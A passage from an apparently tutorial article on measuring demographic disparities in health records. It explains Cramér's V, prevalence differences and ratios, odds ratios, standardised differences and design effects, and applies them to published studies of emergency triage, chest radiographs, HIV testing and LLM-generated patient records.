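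The same value of V can be described differently depending on the benchmarks used. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) compared 86 German e-mail counselling conversations, written as a shareable substitute for confidential data, with 124 real ones, and reported a V of 0.07 across nine types of counsellor statement. Because only two collections are compared, V equals Cohen's w, and 0.07 is below Cohen's benchmark for a small effect. Steigerwald and colleagues chose a deliberately stricter rule, which divides the benchmarks by √8, and so describe 0.07 as small to medium.

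### V in a study of emergency triage

Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, used V on 413,893 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV-ED. The hospital's triage scores, or acuity levels, run from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for those expected to need no tests or procedures. Within each level, the study cross-tabulated the discharge decision, in five groups, with five patient attributes. Andreswari and colleagues expected nearly every test to be significant in so large a sample, so they relied mainly on effect sizes. The table gives V for three of the levels, with p < 0.001 unless otherwise stated.

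| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.046 (p = 0.808) |
| Gender | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.063 (p = 0.122) |
| Age group | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.106 |
| Insurance | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Language | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

For race at level 1, a V of 0.049 indicates a weak association, although the p-value alone might suggest a serious racial disparity in discharge decisions. At level 5, V is almost the same but the p-value is 0.808, mainly because there were fewer visits. The reported V and p-value for gender imply that level 5 had only about 1,800 visits, if all five discharge groups occurred there.

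However, the two values for race are less alike than they look. A p-value of 0.808 means the chi-square statistic was smaller than chance alone would produce on average, so Bergsma's correction would reduce the V of 0.046 to zero. The level 5 visits show no sign of an association with race, though there are too few to rule out a weak one. Readers need the sample size to interpret V in a small subgroup, just as they do for a p-value.

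The study's verbal labels make the associations sound stronger than Cohen's scale would. Andreswari and colleagues list 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, medium and large, but they treat these numbers as upper limits. They therefore label every value below 0.1 "small", including a V of 0.012 for gender at level 4, and label the V of 0.106 for age at level 5 "medium". This scheme has no negligible category, although the scale the study uses for its other effect size does.

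The attributes also have different numbers of categories, which makes their V values hard to compare. Gender has two, so its V of 0.070 at level 1 is also its w. If the study divided race into at least five groups, race's V of 0.049 corresponds to a w of 0.098. Discharge would then be more closely associated with race than with gender by w, even though gender has the higher V.

### What a large V can come from

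Insurance and language have the largest values in the study, and Andreswari and colleagues describe "patient insurance status remaining a major influencing factor". They also advise caution because the dataset lacks information about patients' other illnesses. The way the hospital stores the data suggests another explanation, unrelated to how staff treat patients.

Johnson and colleagues added race and gender to the emergency department's own table in a 2022 release. That table does not include insurance or language, which the hospital documents for each hospital admission, according to MIMIC's *admissions table*. In MIMIC's *edstays table*, an emergency visit has an admission number only if the patient then entered the hospital, so a visit that ended with the patient going home has no insurance or language entry of its own. Andreswari and colleagues joined the emergency data to the admissions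 table and kept "unknown" as a category, so "unknown" may often mean that the hospital did not admit the patient. Admission is also one of the discharge decisions, so V for insurance and language partly measures the association of the outcome with itself.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. In MIMIC-IV-ED, 37% of emergency stays end in admission. Suppose that insurance is recorded only for those stays and is "unknown" for the rest, and that insurance type has no effect on how a stay ends. With five insurance categories, including "unknown", and five discharge groups, w is exactly 1 and V is 0.50, which would count as a large association even though it came entirely from missing data.

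Joining the tables by patient instead of by visit would weaken the effect but not remove it. A patient who went home after one visit may have an insurance entry from an admission on another date. However, PhysioNet, which distributes the data, counts 364,627 people in version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, and only 223,452 of them have a hospitalisation on record. The other 141,000 or so have no admissions entry that could supply their insurance. If half of the visits without an admission belonged to such patients, V in the invented case would still be 0.26.

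These calculations do not show how much of the published 0.37 or 0.49 comes from missing data, and insurance or language may well affect discharge too. But the calculations do mean that the gap between these values and the much lower ones for race is weak evidence that insurance matters more, because the hospital records race for both admitted and discharged patients. If the study joined the tables by visit, dropping the "unknown" category would not settle the question, because almost every remaining patient would have been admitted and the outcome would hardly vary. An auditor would need a source that records insurance when the patient arrives.

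### The ceiling for rare outcomes

V can also be small when the disparity is large. In a two-by-two table, V reaches 1 only if every record in one group carries the label and no record in the other does, which requires the label to be exactly as common as that group. If the label is rarer than both groups, V stays below 1 however large the disparity.

Suppose that every labelled record belongs to one group, which makes up a share g of the dataset, and that the label's overall prevalence p is no larger than g. The group's conditional prevalence is then p / g, the other group's is zero, and Δ is also p / g. Putting this into the formula for phi gives the largest value that these totals allow in that direction:

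φ_max = √( p(1 − g) / (g(1 − p)) ).

For two groups of equal size, this simplifies to √(p / (1 − p)). The table below compares the ceiling with V when the label is twice as common in one group as in the other.

| Overall prevalence | V if one group has twice the prevalence | V if one group has every case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.032 |

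At a prevalence of 1%, the most extreme disparity possible barely reaches Cohen's value for a small effect. When a label is twice as prevalent in one group as in another, V ranges from 0.011 if the label is rare to 0.33 if it is common. An auditor who ranks labels by V will therefore tend to put common findings at the top and rare diseases at the bottom, whatever their relative disparities.

When groups differ in size, the maximum possible V also depends on the direction of the disparity. Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the records and a diagnosis appears in 1% of all records. If doctors record the diagnosis only in minority patients, V is 0.30. If they never record it in minority patients, V is 0.034. An audit with a cutoff of 0.1 would flag only the first pattern, even though a diagnosis that doctors consistently miss in one group is among the main things the audit should find.

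### The aspirin trial

The best-known example of a small phi comes from the Physicians' Health Study, a randomised trial of aspirin among male American doctors. In the trial's preliminary results, 104 of 11,037 doctors who took aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 189 of 11,034 who took a placebo. The rates were 0.94% and 1.71%, so aspirin reduced the risk by about 45%. The chi-square statistic is 25.0, with a p-value of about 0.0000006, but phi is only 0.034. Heart attacks were so uncommon that phi could not have exceeded about 0.12 even if all of them had occurred in the placebo group.

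In 1990 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal used this trial to argue against dismissing small correlations. Phi squared is 0.0011, which is usually taken to mean that aspirin accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in heart attacks. Yet the researchers had ended the aspirin part of the trial early because the benefit was so clear. To make such correlations easier to understand, Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin had devised a display that converts a correlation into two percentages, 50% plus and minus half the correlation. A phi of 0.034 becomes heart attack rates of 51.7% without aspirin and 48.3% with it.

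Critics such as Kenneth McGraw objected that the display assumes an outcome that affects half of all participants. For the aspirin trial, this assumption inflates the absolute difference in risk from 0.77 to 3.4 percentage points and shrinks the relative reduction from 45% to under 7%. Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, argued in 2009 that correlations from such trials should not be used as a benchmark for psychological research. Most of the doctors would not have had a heart attack with or without aspirin, and including them makes the correlation very low.

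Rosenthal's warning still holds despite these objections. An effect with a phi of 0.034 can matter to patients, and his critics' explanation of why phi is so low gives an auditor another reason not to dismiss the effect. The display is harder to defend, because reporting the trial's two actual rates is simpler and does not distort the result.

Another possible remedy is to divide phi by its ceiling, which gives 0.29 for the aspirin trial. With groups of equal size, however, the result is always (R − 1) / (R + 1), where R is the higher rate divided by the lower one (1.82 in this trial), so the adjustment only restates that ratio in a less familiar form.

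### A study of 907,395 HIV tests

A very large clinical dataset can include both a rare outcome and a small group. *Temporal dynamics and demographic specificity of provider-initiated HIV testing in China* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 907,395 HIV tests at a hospital in Nanjing. Most were routine, for example before surgery or during pregnancy. Staff recommended the other 27,892 because of the patient's symptoms, history or risk of infection.

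In 2017, 7 of 843 recommended tests were positive (0.83%), compared with 76 of 75,341 routine tests (0.10%). The positivity rate was about 8 times as high for recommended tests, but V is only 0.023, partly because recommended tests made up just 1.1% of that year's total. With these positivity rates and groups of equal size, V would have been 0.054.

Sun and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 55.2 for 2017, but their counts give 40.8. Even the lower figure is unreliable, because the expected count of positive results among the recommended tests is only 0.92 under independence, well below the usual minimum of 5. That cell contributes 40.3 of the 40.8. The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than 200,000 times smaller than the value of about 0.00004 from Fisher's exact test. The association is still clear, but the approximation exaggerates the evidence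 for it.

For all eight years together, positivity was 0.51% for recommended tests and 0.10% for routine tests. The expected number of positives is now 31, so the test is valid. The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 718.5 and a V of 0.028, but recalculating from the counts again gives different values, 409 and 0.021. Sun and colleagues conclude from their V that the difference has limited practical significance, and suggest that the unequal numbers of tests may explain the low value. That explanation undermines their conclusion, because the number of routine tests does not affect the positivity rate of recommended tests.

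Knowing the maximum possible V also helps a reader catch errors. Men had 67.5% of the recommended tests and 41.8% of the routine ones, and the paper reports a V of 0.44 for this difference, which it calls a strong association. With these totals, V could not have exceeded 0.21 even if every recommended test had gone to a man. The V calculated from the counts is 0.09. A gap of almost 26 percentage points falls below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, again because there were far fewer recommended tests than routine ones.

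V can also overstate the association across a table when a few patients account for most of it. Sun and colleagues cross-tabulated test result with five risk categories for patients tested on staff recommendation, and report a V of 0.046. The V calculated from the counts is 0.17, almost entirely because of nine people who injected drugs. Six of them tested positive, compared with the 0.05 expected if test result and risk category were independent. Without these nine, V for the remaining 27,883 patients is 0.008.

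## Conditional prevalence, differences and ratios

Cramér's V summarizes a contingency table in one number, but that number depends partly on how rare the label is and how unequal the groups are in size. An auditor comparing two groups on a yes-or-no label can use the two conditional prevalences instead. In the invented hospital, these are 30% for men and 17.5% for women. The auditor can subtract one from the other, divide one by the other, or compare the odds.

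### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

The prevalence difference is 30 − 17.5 = 12.5 percentage points, so there are 12.5 more labelled records per 100 men than per 100 women. Multiplying the difference by the size of a group gives a number of patients. If the 80 women had the men's prevalence, 10 more of them would carry the label (24 instead of 14).

The prevalence ratio is 30 / 17.5 = 1.71, so the label is 1.71 times as common in one group as in the other. The ratio is interpreted the same way whether the label is common or rare.

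The odds of a label are the number of records with it divided by the number without it. They are 36 / 84 = 0.43 for men and 14 / 66 = 0.21 for women, so the odds ratio is 2.02. Researchers report odds ratios mainly because logistic regression, the usual way to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for age and other variables, produces them. Selecting patients by whether they have a disease also distorts the other two measures but not the odds ratio. If a research team collects 500 patients with a disease and 500 without it, the prevalence in its dataset is 50% by design, but the odds ratio still estimates the population's odds ratio.

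Readers often take an odds ratio for a prevalence ratio. With p₁ and p₂ for the two prevalences, the two are related by

odds ratio = prevalence ratio × (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁).

Misreading the odds ratio as a prevalence ratio does little harm when the label is rare, because the last factor is then close to 1. When the label is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the prevalence ratio, so the same mistake exaggerates the disparity.

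Each measure needs a confidence interval. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ records, and a, b, c and d are the four cell counts, the usual large-sample standard errors are

difference: √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

logarithm of the ratio: √( (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) )

logarithm of the odds ratio: √( 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d ).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its estimates spread unevenly around the true value. Taking logarithms makes the spread more even, so the auditor calculates the interval for a ratio on the log scale and then converts the two limits back.

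| Measure, men compared with women | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence difference | 12.5 points | 0.8 to 24.2 |
| Prevalence ratio | 1.71 | 0.99 to 2.97 |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 1.01 to 4.05 |

The interval for the ratio just includes 1 (no disparity), although the chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.046. All these methods are approximations and can disagree slightly when the evidence is borderline. The width of the intervals matters more than this disagreement, because with 200 records the men's prevalence could be nearly equal to the women's or almost three times as high.

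### Five comparisons of chest radiographs

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained models on all the usable images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They published each group's share of the images and the prevalence of three labels in each group. An auditor can rebuild the contingency tables from these percentages. For example, their version of MIMIC-CXR has 376,206 images, of which 60.66% belong to White patients, and 1.98% of those, or about 4,520 images, carry the fracture label.

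The table below uses counts reconstructed in this way from rounded percentages. Differences and ratios compare the higher prevalence with the lower one. The 95% intervals, in brackets, treat every image as independent for now, but many patients had several images, so the true intervals are wider. "No Finding" is the label for a radiograph with no abnormality. Uncertain fractures count as absent, as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

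| Label and dataset | Prevalence | χ² | V | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, CheXpert | Men 9.88%, women 10.22% | 6.9 | 0.006 | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.59) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| Fracture, MIMIC-CXR | White 1.98%, Black 0.74% | 424 | 0.038 | 1.24 (1.15 to 1.33) | 2.68 (2.43 to 2.95) |
| No Finding, MIMIC-CXR | White 34.60%, Black 44.29% | 1,891 | 0.081 | 9.69 (9.24 to 10.14) | 1.28 (1.27 to 1.29) |
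| Fracture, CheXpert | White 4.45%, Black 2.44% | 108 | 0.028 | 2.01 (1.71 to 2.31) | 1.82 (1.62 to 2.05) |
| Fracture, MIMIC-CXR | Men 1.88%, women 1.46% | 100 | 0.016 | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.35) |

A p-value cutoff of 0.05 would flag all five comparisons and a V cutoff of 0.1 would flag none, so neither cutoff identifies which disparities deserve attention.

The comparison of men and women in CheXpert has a p-value of about 0.009, which many papers would report as a significant sex difference. Rounding in the published percentages hardly affects this result, since the chi-square statistic would be between about 6.5 and 7.3 whatever the unrounded values were. But women have only one more "No Finding" label than men for every 294 images, or 1.03 times the rate. A difference this small seems unlikely to matter for any use of the dataset.

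The racial comparison for fracture in MIMIC-CXR shows the opposite problem. Its V of 0.038 is well below Cohen's benchmark for a small effect, so an auditor who relied on V would dismiss it. Yet the label is 2.7 times as common on White patients' images as on Black patients' images. About 435 of the Black patients' images have the label, but about 1,160 would if it were as common as on White patients' images. V is low largely because the label is rare, which limits how high V can be. Even if every fracture label in these two groups belonged to a White patient, V would be only about 0.067.

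"No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR has a V of 0.081, which is also below Cohen's benchmark, but its prevalence difference is almost 10 percentage points. The label is common, so rarity does not explain the low V. Its odds ratio of 1.50 could be misread as "50% more common", but the prevalence ratio is 1.28. For fracture in the same dataset, the odds ratio (2.71) and the prevalence ratio (2.68) are nearly the same.

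### The standardised difference

Medical researchers who compare treated with untreated patients have long had to judge whether the two groups are alike at the outset, and many now use the standardised difference for this instead of a p-value. For a yes-or-no variable, Yang and Dalton (2012), in *A unified approach to measuring the effect size between two groups*, give the formula

d = (p₁ − p₂) / √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2 ).

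The standardised difference divides the gap between groups by a typical standard deviation of the variable within a group. This lets readers compare variables measured on different scales, such as age and the presence of diabetes.

*Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) applied the standardised difference to 9,104 heart attack patients in Ontario, about a third of whom left hospital with a statin prescription. Chronic heart failure affected 4.5% of those without a prescription and 3.0% of those with one. The p-value was below 0.001, but the standardised difference was only 0.079. High blood lipids, which statins treat, affected 18.8% of those without a prescription and 57.8% of those with one, a standardised difference of 0.91. The p-value was again below 0.001, so it did not show that this imbalance was much larger.

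Unlike V, the standardised difference does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups. When the groups are the same size, it is about twice phi, and Austin found in another paper that year that a value of 0.1 corresponds to a phi of 0.05. MIMIC-CXR has almost four images of White patients for every image of a Black patient. For fracture, the standardised difference is 0.107 and phi is 0.038, but phi would have been 0.054 if the groups were the same size.

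Researchers do not agree on how large a standardised difference must be to matter. Austin notes that some use 0.1, and that the right threshold probably depends on how strongly the variable predicts the outcome. Yang and Dalton's sample table uses 0.2, and SAS's *The PSMATCH Procedure*, a statistical software manual, gives 0.25. The racial gap for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR is 0.199, which counts as an imbalance under the 0.1 threshold but not under the other two.

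Austin calculated that for a continuous variable with no true difference between two groups of n patients each, 95% of samples would give a standardised difference within 1.96 × √(2/n) of zero. Yang and Dalton suggest this limit as a possible cutoff, but using it amounts to a significance test, because the limit shrinks as the dataset grows. The standardised difference was meant to avoid that dependence on sample size. With 100,000 patients in each group, the limit is 0.009. The trivial sex difference in CheXpert, at 0.011, would exceed the limit for its group sizes. *Comparison of patient, hospitalization and center characteristics*, a study of French myeloma centres, cites the same rule but treats any value below 0.1 as negligible.

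The standardised difference also shares V's weakness with rare conditions. Among Austin's patients, 0.8% of those without a statin prescription had been in cardiogenic shock, compared with 0.4% of those with one. Shock was almost twice as common in the group without a prescription, but the standardised difference was 0.046. If a label never appears in one group and has prevalence p in the other, the formula reduces to √(2p / (1 − p)). This is below 0.1 whenever p is below about 0.5%, so an auditor using that cutoff could overlook the absence of a rare diagnosis from one group's records.

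### Which disparity is larger?

The table of radiographs contains two racial comparisons for fracture. Measured by the ratio, the disparity is larger in the Boston data (2.68 against 1.82). Measured by the difference, it is larger at Stanford (2.01 points against 1.24). The confidence intervals for the two hospitals do not overlap on either measure, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The two measures are linked by

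difference = lower prevalence × (ratio − 1).

For Boston this gives 0.74 × 1.68 = 1.24 points, and for Stanford 2.44 × 0.82 = 2.01 points. Stanford's relative gap is smaller, but the label is more than three times as common among Black patients at Stanford as among those in Boston. The same formula explains why the differences in MIMIC-CXR are 0.42 points for fracture between men and women and 9.69 points for "No Finding" between Black and White patients, although the two ratios are practically equal.

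For one label at one hospital, differences and ratios rank the groups in the same order, provided that the auditor measures both from a fixed reference group. This is because dividing every difference by the same reference rate cannot change their order. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005) illustrate this in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* with infant mortality in the United States in 2000. They used infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, who had the lowest rate, as the reference group. In both absolute and relative terms, the rate for infants of non-Hispanic Black mothers was about two and a half times as far from the reference rate as the rate for infants of American Indian or Alaska Native mothers. Across labels, hospitals or years, however, the reference rate changes, so the two measures can disagree.

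In public health, most of the argument over differences and ratios has come from changes over time. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares prostate cancer death rates among Black and White men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the ratio of the two rates rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. Both rates fell, by 31% for Black men and 36% for White men. Because the Black rate started much higher, its smaller percentage decline was still a larger drop in deaths per 100,000. The reverse happened as obesity became more common among American men. The difference between less and more educated men rose from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

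The difference and the ratio can disagree about whether a gap has widened when prevalence rises in both populations or falls in both, as Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) describe in *Measuring health disparities*. Otherwise the two measures always agree, for example when one rate rises and the other falls.

Harper and colleagues argue that choosing between the measures involves a moral judgment, because reporting only the ratio treats equality as important in itself, whatever happens to the overall level of disease. They imagine a treatment that reduces prostate cancer deaths to 1.0 per 100,000 White men and 2.2 per 100,000 Black men. The ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, though very few men in either group would die of the disease. This is a good argument against relying on the ratio alone, but the difference alone can also mislead. If doctors missed a rare disease in half of the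 patients who had it in one group, the difference in diagnosed prevalence would be very small in percentage points.

Whether a difference or a ratio is more suitable can depend on how the disparity arises. Suppose that fractures are equally common in two groups but radiologists overlook half of them in one group. The ratio is then 2 at any hospital, while the difference depends on how common fractures are. Suppose instead that a labelling program wrongly marks a fracture on 1% of one group's fracture-free images. The difference then stays close to 1 percentage point, while the ratio varies between hospitals. Auditors seldom know the mechanism beforehand, which is a practical reason to calculate both. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that many studies still give only relative measures, although reviews of the subject typically recommend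 reporting both, as do the STROBE guidelines for observational studies.

The choice also affects automated checks. In *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records*, Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses language models to write tests comparing health records with published figures. The share of failed tests changed more when they varied the permitted relative deviation from 10% to 30% than when they varied the cutoff for the standardised difference from 0.2 to 0.8. A 10% tolerance is strict for rare conditions, since a disease with an expected prevalence of 1.0% fails the test if its observed prevalence is 1.2%.

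### Recoding a label as its absence

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts the images with a label or those without it, and the fracture data from MIMIC-CXR look quite different in the second case.

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| White patients' images | 1.98% | 98.02% |
| Black patients' images | 0.74% | 99.26% |
| Difference, White minus Black | 1.24 points | −1.24 points |
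| Ratio, White to Black | 2.68 | 0.99 |
| Odds ratio, White to Black | 2.71 | 0.37 |

The difference only changes sign, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal (1 / 2.71 = 0.37). Chi-square, V and the size of the standardised difference stay the same. But the ratio goes from showing a large disparity to showing almost none, because 98.02% and 99.26% are nearly equal in relative terms. This problem is most awkward for "No Finding", which is itself the absence of something. In the same images, Black patients have the label 1.28 times as often as White patients, and White patients lack it 1.17 times as often as Black patients.

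Whether a disparity appears to shrink or grow can even depend on which outcome is measured. In an example from Keppel and colleagues, the share of women aged 40 and over with a recent mammogram rose from 52.7% in 1990 to 68.0% in 1998 among non-Hispanic White women, and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The disparity appeared to shrink when measured by the White-to-Hispanic ratio for having a mammogram, which fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but to grow when measured by the Hispanic-to-White ratio for not having one, which rose from 1.16 to 1.24. Keppel and colleagues recommended measuring every disparity by the adverse outcome, here not having a mammogram, so that reports would at least be consistent.

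The lawyer James Scanlan, who had brought the problem to the statisticians' attention, considers this remedy arbitrary. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) explains the pattern with a hypothetical test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fails, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail, assuming that scores follow bell curves. Although no one's score has changed, the ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, and the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. The difference also falls, from 17 to 8 percentage points, and the odds ratio rises from about 2.3 to 2.8.

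The same may be true of labels extracted from radiology reports. A program that marks a fracture only when the report is definite has a stricter threshold than one that also accepts "possible fracture". Changing the threshold could change the ratio of labeled fracture rates between racial groups, even if the reports stayed the same.

Scanlan prefers to estimate how far apart the two bell curves would have to be to produce the observed rates. On that scale, the racial gap for fracture in MIMIC-CXR is about 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the 0.25 for "No Finding". The calculation assumes that a bell curve of the same width underlies each group's rate, which cannot be confirmed from two prevalences.

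Scanlan goes further and says that almost nothing researchers have concluded about the size of health disparities, or about changes in them, has had a sound statistical basis. That is true only if the goal is to measure the underlying forces that make two groups' rates differ. An auditor who wants to know how many more images in one group lack a fracture label can rely on the difference, even though it varies with prevalence. Scanlan's warning applies more strongly to comparisons between a rare label and a common one, or between two hospitals that label at different rates. Even Keppel's rule is hard to follow for a diagnosis label, because a low prevalence could mean less disease or more missed disease, and the auditor may not know whether having the label or lacking it is the adverse outcome.

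### The direction of conditioning

All these measures start from the conditional prevalence, P(label | group). Many papers report P(group | label) instead, the share of labelled records that belong to the group. The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(group | label) = P(label | group) × P(group) / P(label).

P(group) is the group's share of the whole dataset, so a group can account for a larger share of the cases just because it makes up more of the dataset. Suppose that 10% of every group's images carry a label and that Black patients contribute 10% of all images, and therefore 10% of the labelled images. If their share of all images rises to 30%, their share of labelled images also rises to 30%, even though the label still appears on only 10% of their images.

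In the radiograph data, the prevalence of the fracture label among Black patients is 0.74% in MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and 2.44% in CheXpert, from Stanford. Black patients nevertheless account for a larger share of the fracture labels in MIMIC-CXR (about 6.9%, compared with 3.2% in CheXpert), because they contribute 15.6% of its images and only 5.4% of CheXpert's.

A chi-square test cannot reveal the mix-up, because swapping the rows and columns of a table leaves the statistic, the p-value, V and the odds ratio unchanged. The swap does change the difference and the ratio. An auditor can still use a group's share of the cases by dividing it by the group's share of the dataset, which gives the group's prevalence divided by the overall prevalence. For Black patients and fracture in MIMIC-CXR, both calculations give 0.44 (6.9% / 15.6% and 0.74% / 1.68%).

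Audits of a model's outputs also involve choosing which variable to condition on. Demographic parity, one of the fairness criteria that Zhang and colleagues list, requires a model to flag the same share of every group, so it conditions on the group. If nearly all the patients are White, a model can satisfy this criterion even though nearly all the patients it flags are White.

### Synthetic health records

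Sometimes P(group | label) is the right quantity to study. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked seven open language models, all since superseded, to write invented patient records for possible use in teaching or in training other models. Each model wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all. The researchers calculated what share of the patients with each disease the models made female or male, and compared it with published US figures. They could not use the records to estimate how common a disease was among women or men, because they had fixed the number of records per disease.

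Huang and colleagues first used a chi-square test to check whether the patients each model generated departed from the real distribution. For sex, the departures were significant in 17 or 18 of the 20 diseases for five of the models, and in 14 for the other two. The only diseases with no significant departure for any model were preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. To measure direction and size, they then subtracted each group's real share from its generated share and counted the group as over- or under-represented if the difference exceeded 10 percentage points in either direction. They call the difference the statistical parity difference, although in fairness research that name usually refers to a comparison of predicted prevalence between groups.

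Separating the steps was useful because, with 1,000 records and an even split between the sexes, the test becomes significant at a gap of about 3 points. Significance alone would not have distinguished small departures from huge ones. Llama 2-13B's generated patients with hypertension were 95.7% men, compared with 52.2% in reality, a difference of 43.5 points. Yi-34B's generated patients with multiple sclerosis were 77.7% women, compared with 75.8% in reality, a difference that was not significant.

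The 10-point limit can miss large relative disparities when a group is small. Black patients make up 6.5% of Americans with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the study's reference data. Yi-6B generated 1,000 records of the disease with no Black patients, but the 6.5-point shortfall is within the limit. The ratio of the generated share to the reference share would be zero, making the omission clear.

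Averages of signed differences can hide large errors too. Across all 20 diseases, Qwen-14B over-represented Black patients by a mean of only 2.7 points. But it over-represented them by 59.4 points for sarcoidosis and under-represented them by 30.4 points for hepatitis B, for which it produced no Black patients.

Some of the reported differences also depend on the denominator. The smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, gave no sex in 15.3% of its lupus records. Huang and colleagues kept those records in the total, which put women at 77.2%, 12.1 points below their real share of 89.3%, and they marked women as under-represented. Among the records that stated a sex, 91.1% of the patients were women, slightly more than in reality. The study's chi-square test showed no significant departure for this model and disease, which suggests that the researchers left the incomplete records out of the test but included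 them when calculating the difference.

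## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

A p-value accounts only for random error, which arises from chance in which patients a sample includes. A larger dataset reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose that 10.0% of the patients in each of two equal groups have a disease, but the hospital has lost about 5% of the records of healthy patients in one group. The recorded prevalence in that group is then 10.5%. The chi-square test would detect this gap as readily as a real one, rarely with 10,000 records but almost always with one million. Each significant result would be a false positive about the patients, because the disease is equally common in both groups. With one million records, the 95% confidence interval would also exclude the true difference of zero.

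*Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples* (2024) describes the same pattern in simulations, where small violations of a test's assumptions led to wrong conclusions as the samples grew.

### Repeated records

When a dataset contains several records per patient, the random error is larger than the chi-square test assumes. Three radiographs of one patient with a broken rib provide less information than radiographs of three different patients, because if one of that patient's radiographs has the fracture label, the other two probably do too.

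Suppose that a dataset has K patients with m images each. On a single image, a label with prevalence p has variance v = p(1 − p). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the labels on two images of the same patient. The variance of one patient's number of labelled images is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Different patients are independent, so the variance for all K patients is K times as large. Dividing by the square of the number of images, (Km)², gives the variance of the estimated prevalence:

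(v / Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Km independent images would have. The second is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect equals 1 if the labels of a patient's images are unrelated, and m, the number of images per patient, if they are always the same. Recorded race and sex are normally the same for all of a patient's images, so the full design effect applies when an auditor compares groups.

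CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, or about 3.4 per patient. Assuming a within-patient correlation ρ of 0.5, the design effect is about 2.2. The chi-square statistic comparing "No Finding" in men and women then falls from 6.9 to 3.1, and the p-value rises from 0.009 to about 0.08. The confidence interval for the difference, originally 0.09 to 0.59 percentage points, widens by a factor of √2.2 and runs from −0.03 to 0.71. The result stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.33. The racial gap for fracture in MIMIC-CXR has a chi-square statistic of 424, which would stay significant unless the design effect were above 110.

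These calculations assume that every patient has the same number of images. If the numbers vary, the auditor replaces m with Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of images of patient i. For example, if half of the patients have one image and half have six, the simple average is 3.5, but the weighted average is 5.3. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is then 3.1 rather than the 2.25 that the simple average would give.

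Adding patients does not solve the problem. With a design effect of 2.2, an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level rejects independence when it is true about 19% of the time, whether the dataset has ten thousand patients or ten million. Adding images of the same patients helps only up to a point, because images of K patients can never provide more information than K / ρ independent images. At a ρ of 0.5, CheXpert's images are equivalent to about 101,000 independent ones, and more images of the same patients could not raise that above about 130,000.

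An auditor can estimate the design effect from the data. The statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed the standard correction for chi-square tests in the 1980s, for surveys that sample people in clusters such as households. A hospital patient with several records is also a cluster. For a two-by-two table, the Rao–Scott correction divides the chi-square statistic by a design effect estimated from the variation between patients. In a larger table, the design effect can differ between comparisons, so the simplest version divides by an average, and a more accurate version also adjusts the degrees of freedom. Survey software can make the correction if the auditor specifies which variable identifies the patient.

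Resampling by patient is more flexible because it works for almost any statistic. The auditor draws patients at random with replacement, includes every image from each patient drawn, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects the correlation within patients, so the auditor does not need to know ρ.

Neither method changes the estimate. A patient with 20 radiographs still counts 20 times towards the prevalence among images, so an auditor who wants the prevalence among patients has to count each patient once.

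### Resampling patients to compare models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used patient resampling to test 133 models on 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model combined a simple classifier for one finding with one of 13 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Of the 133 models, 117 read chest radiographs.

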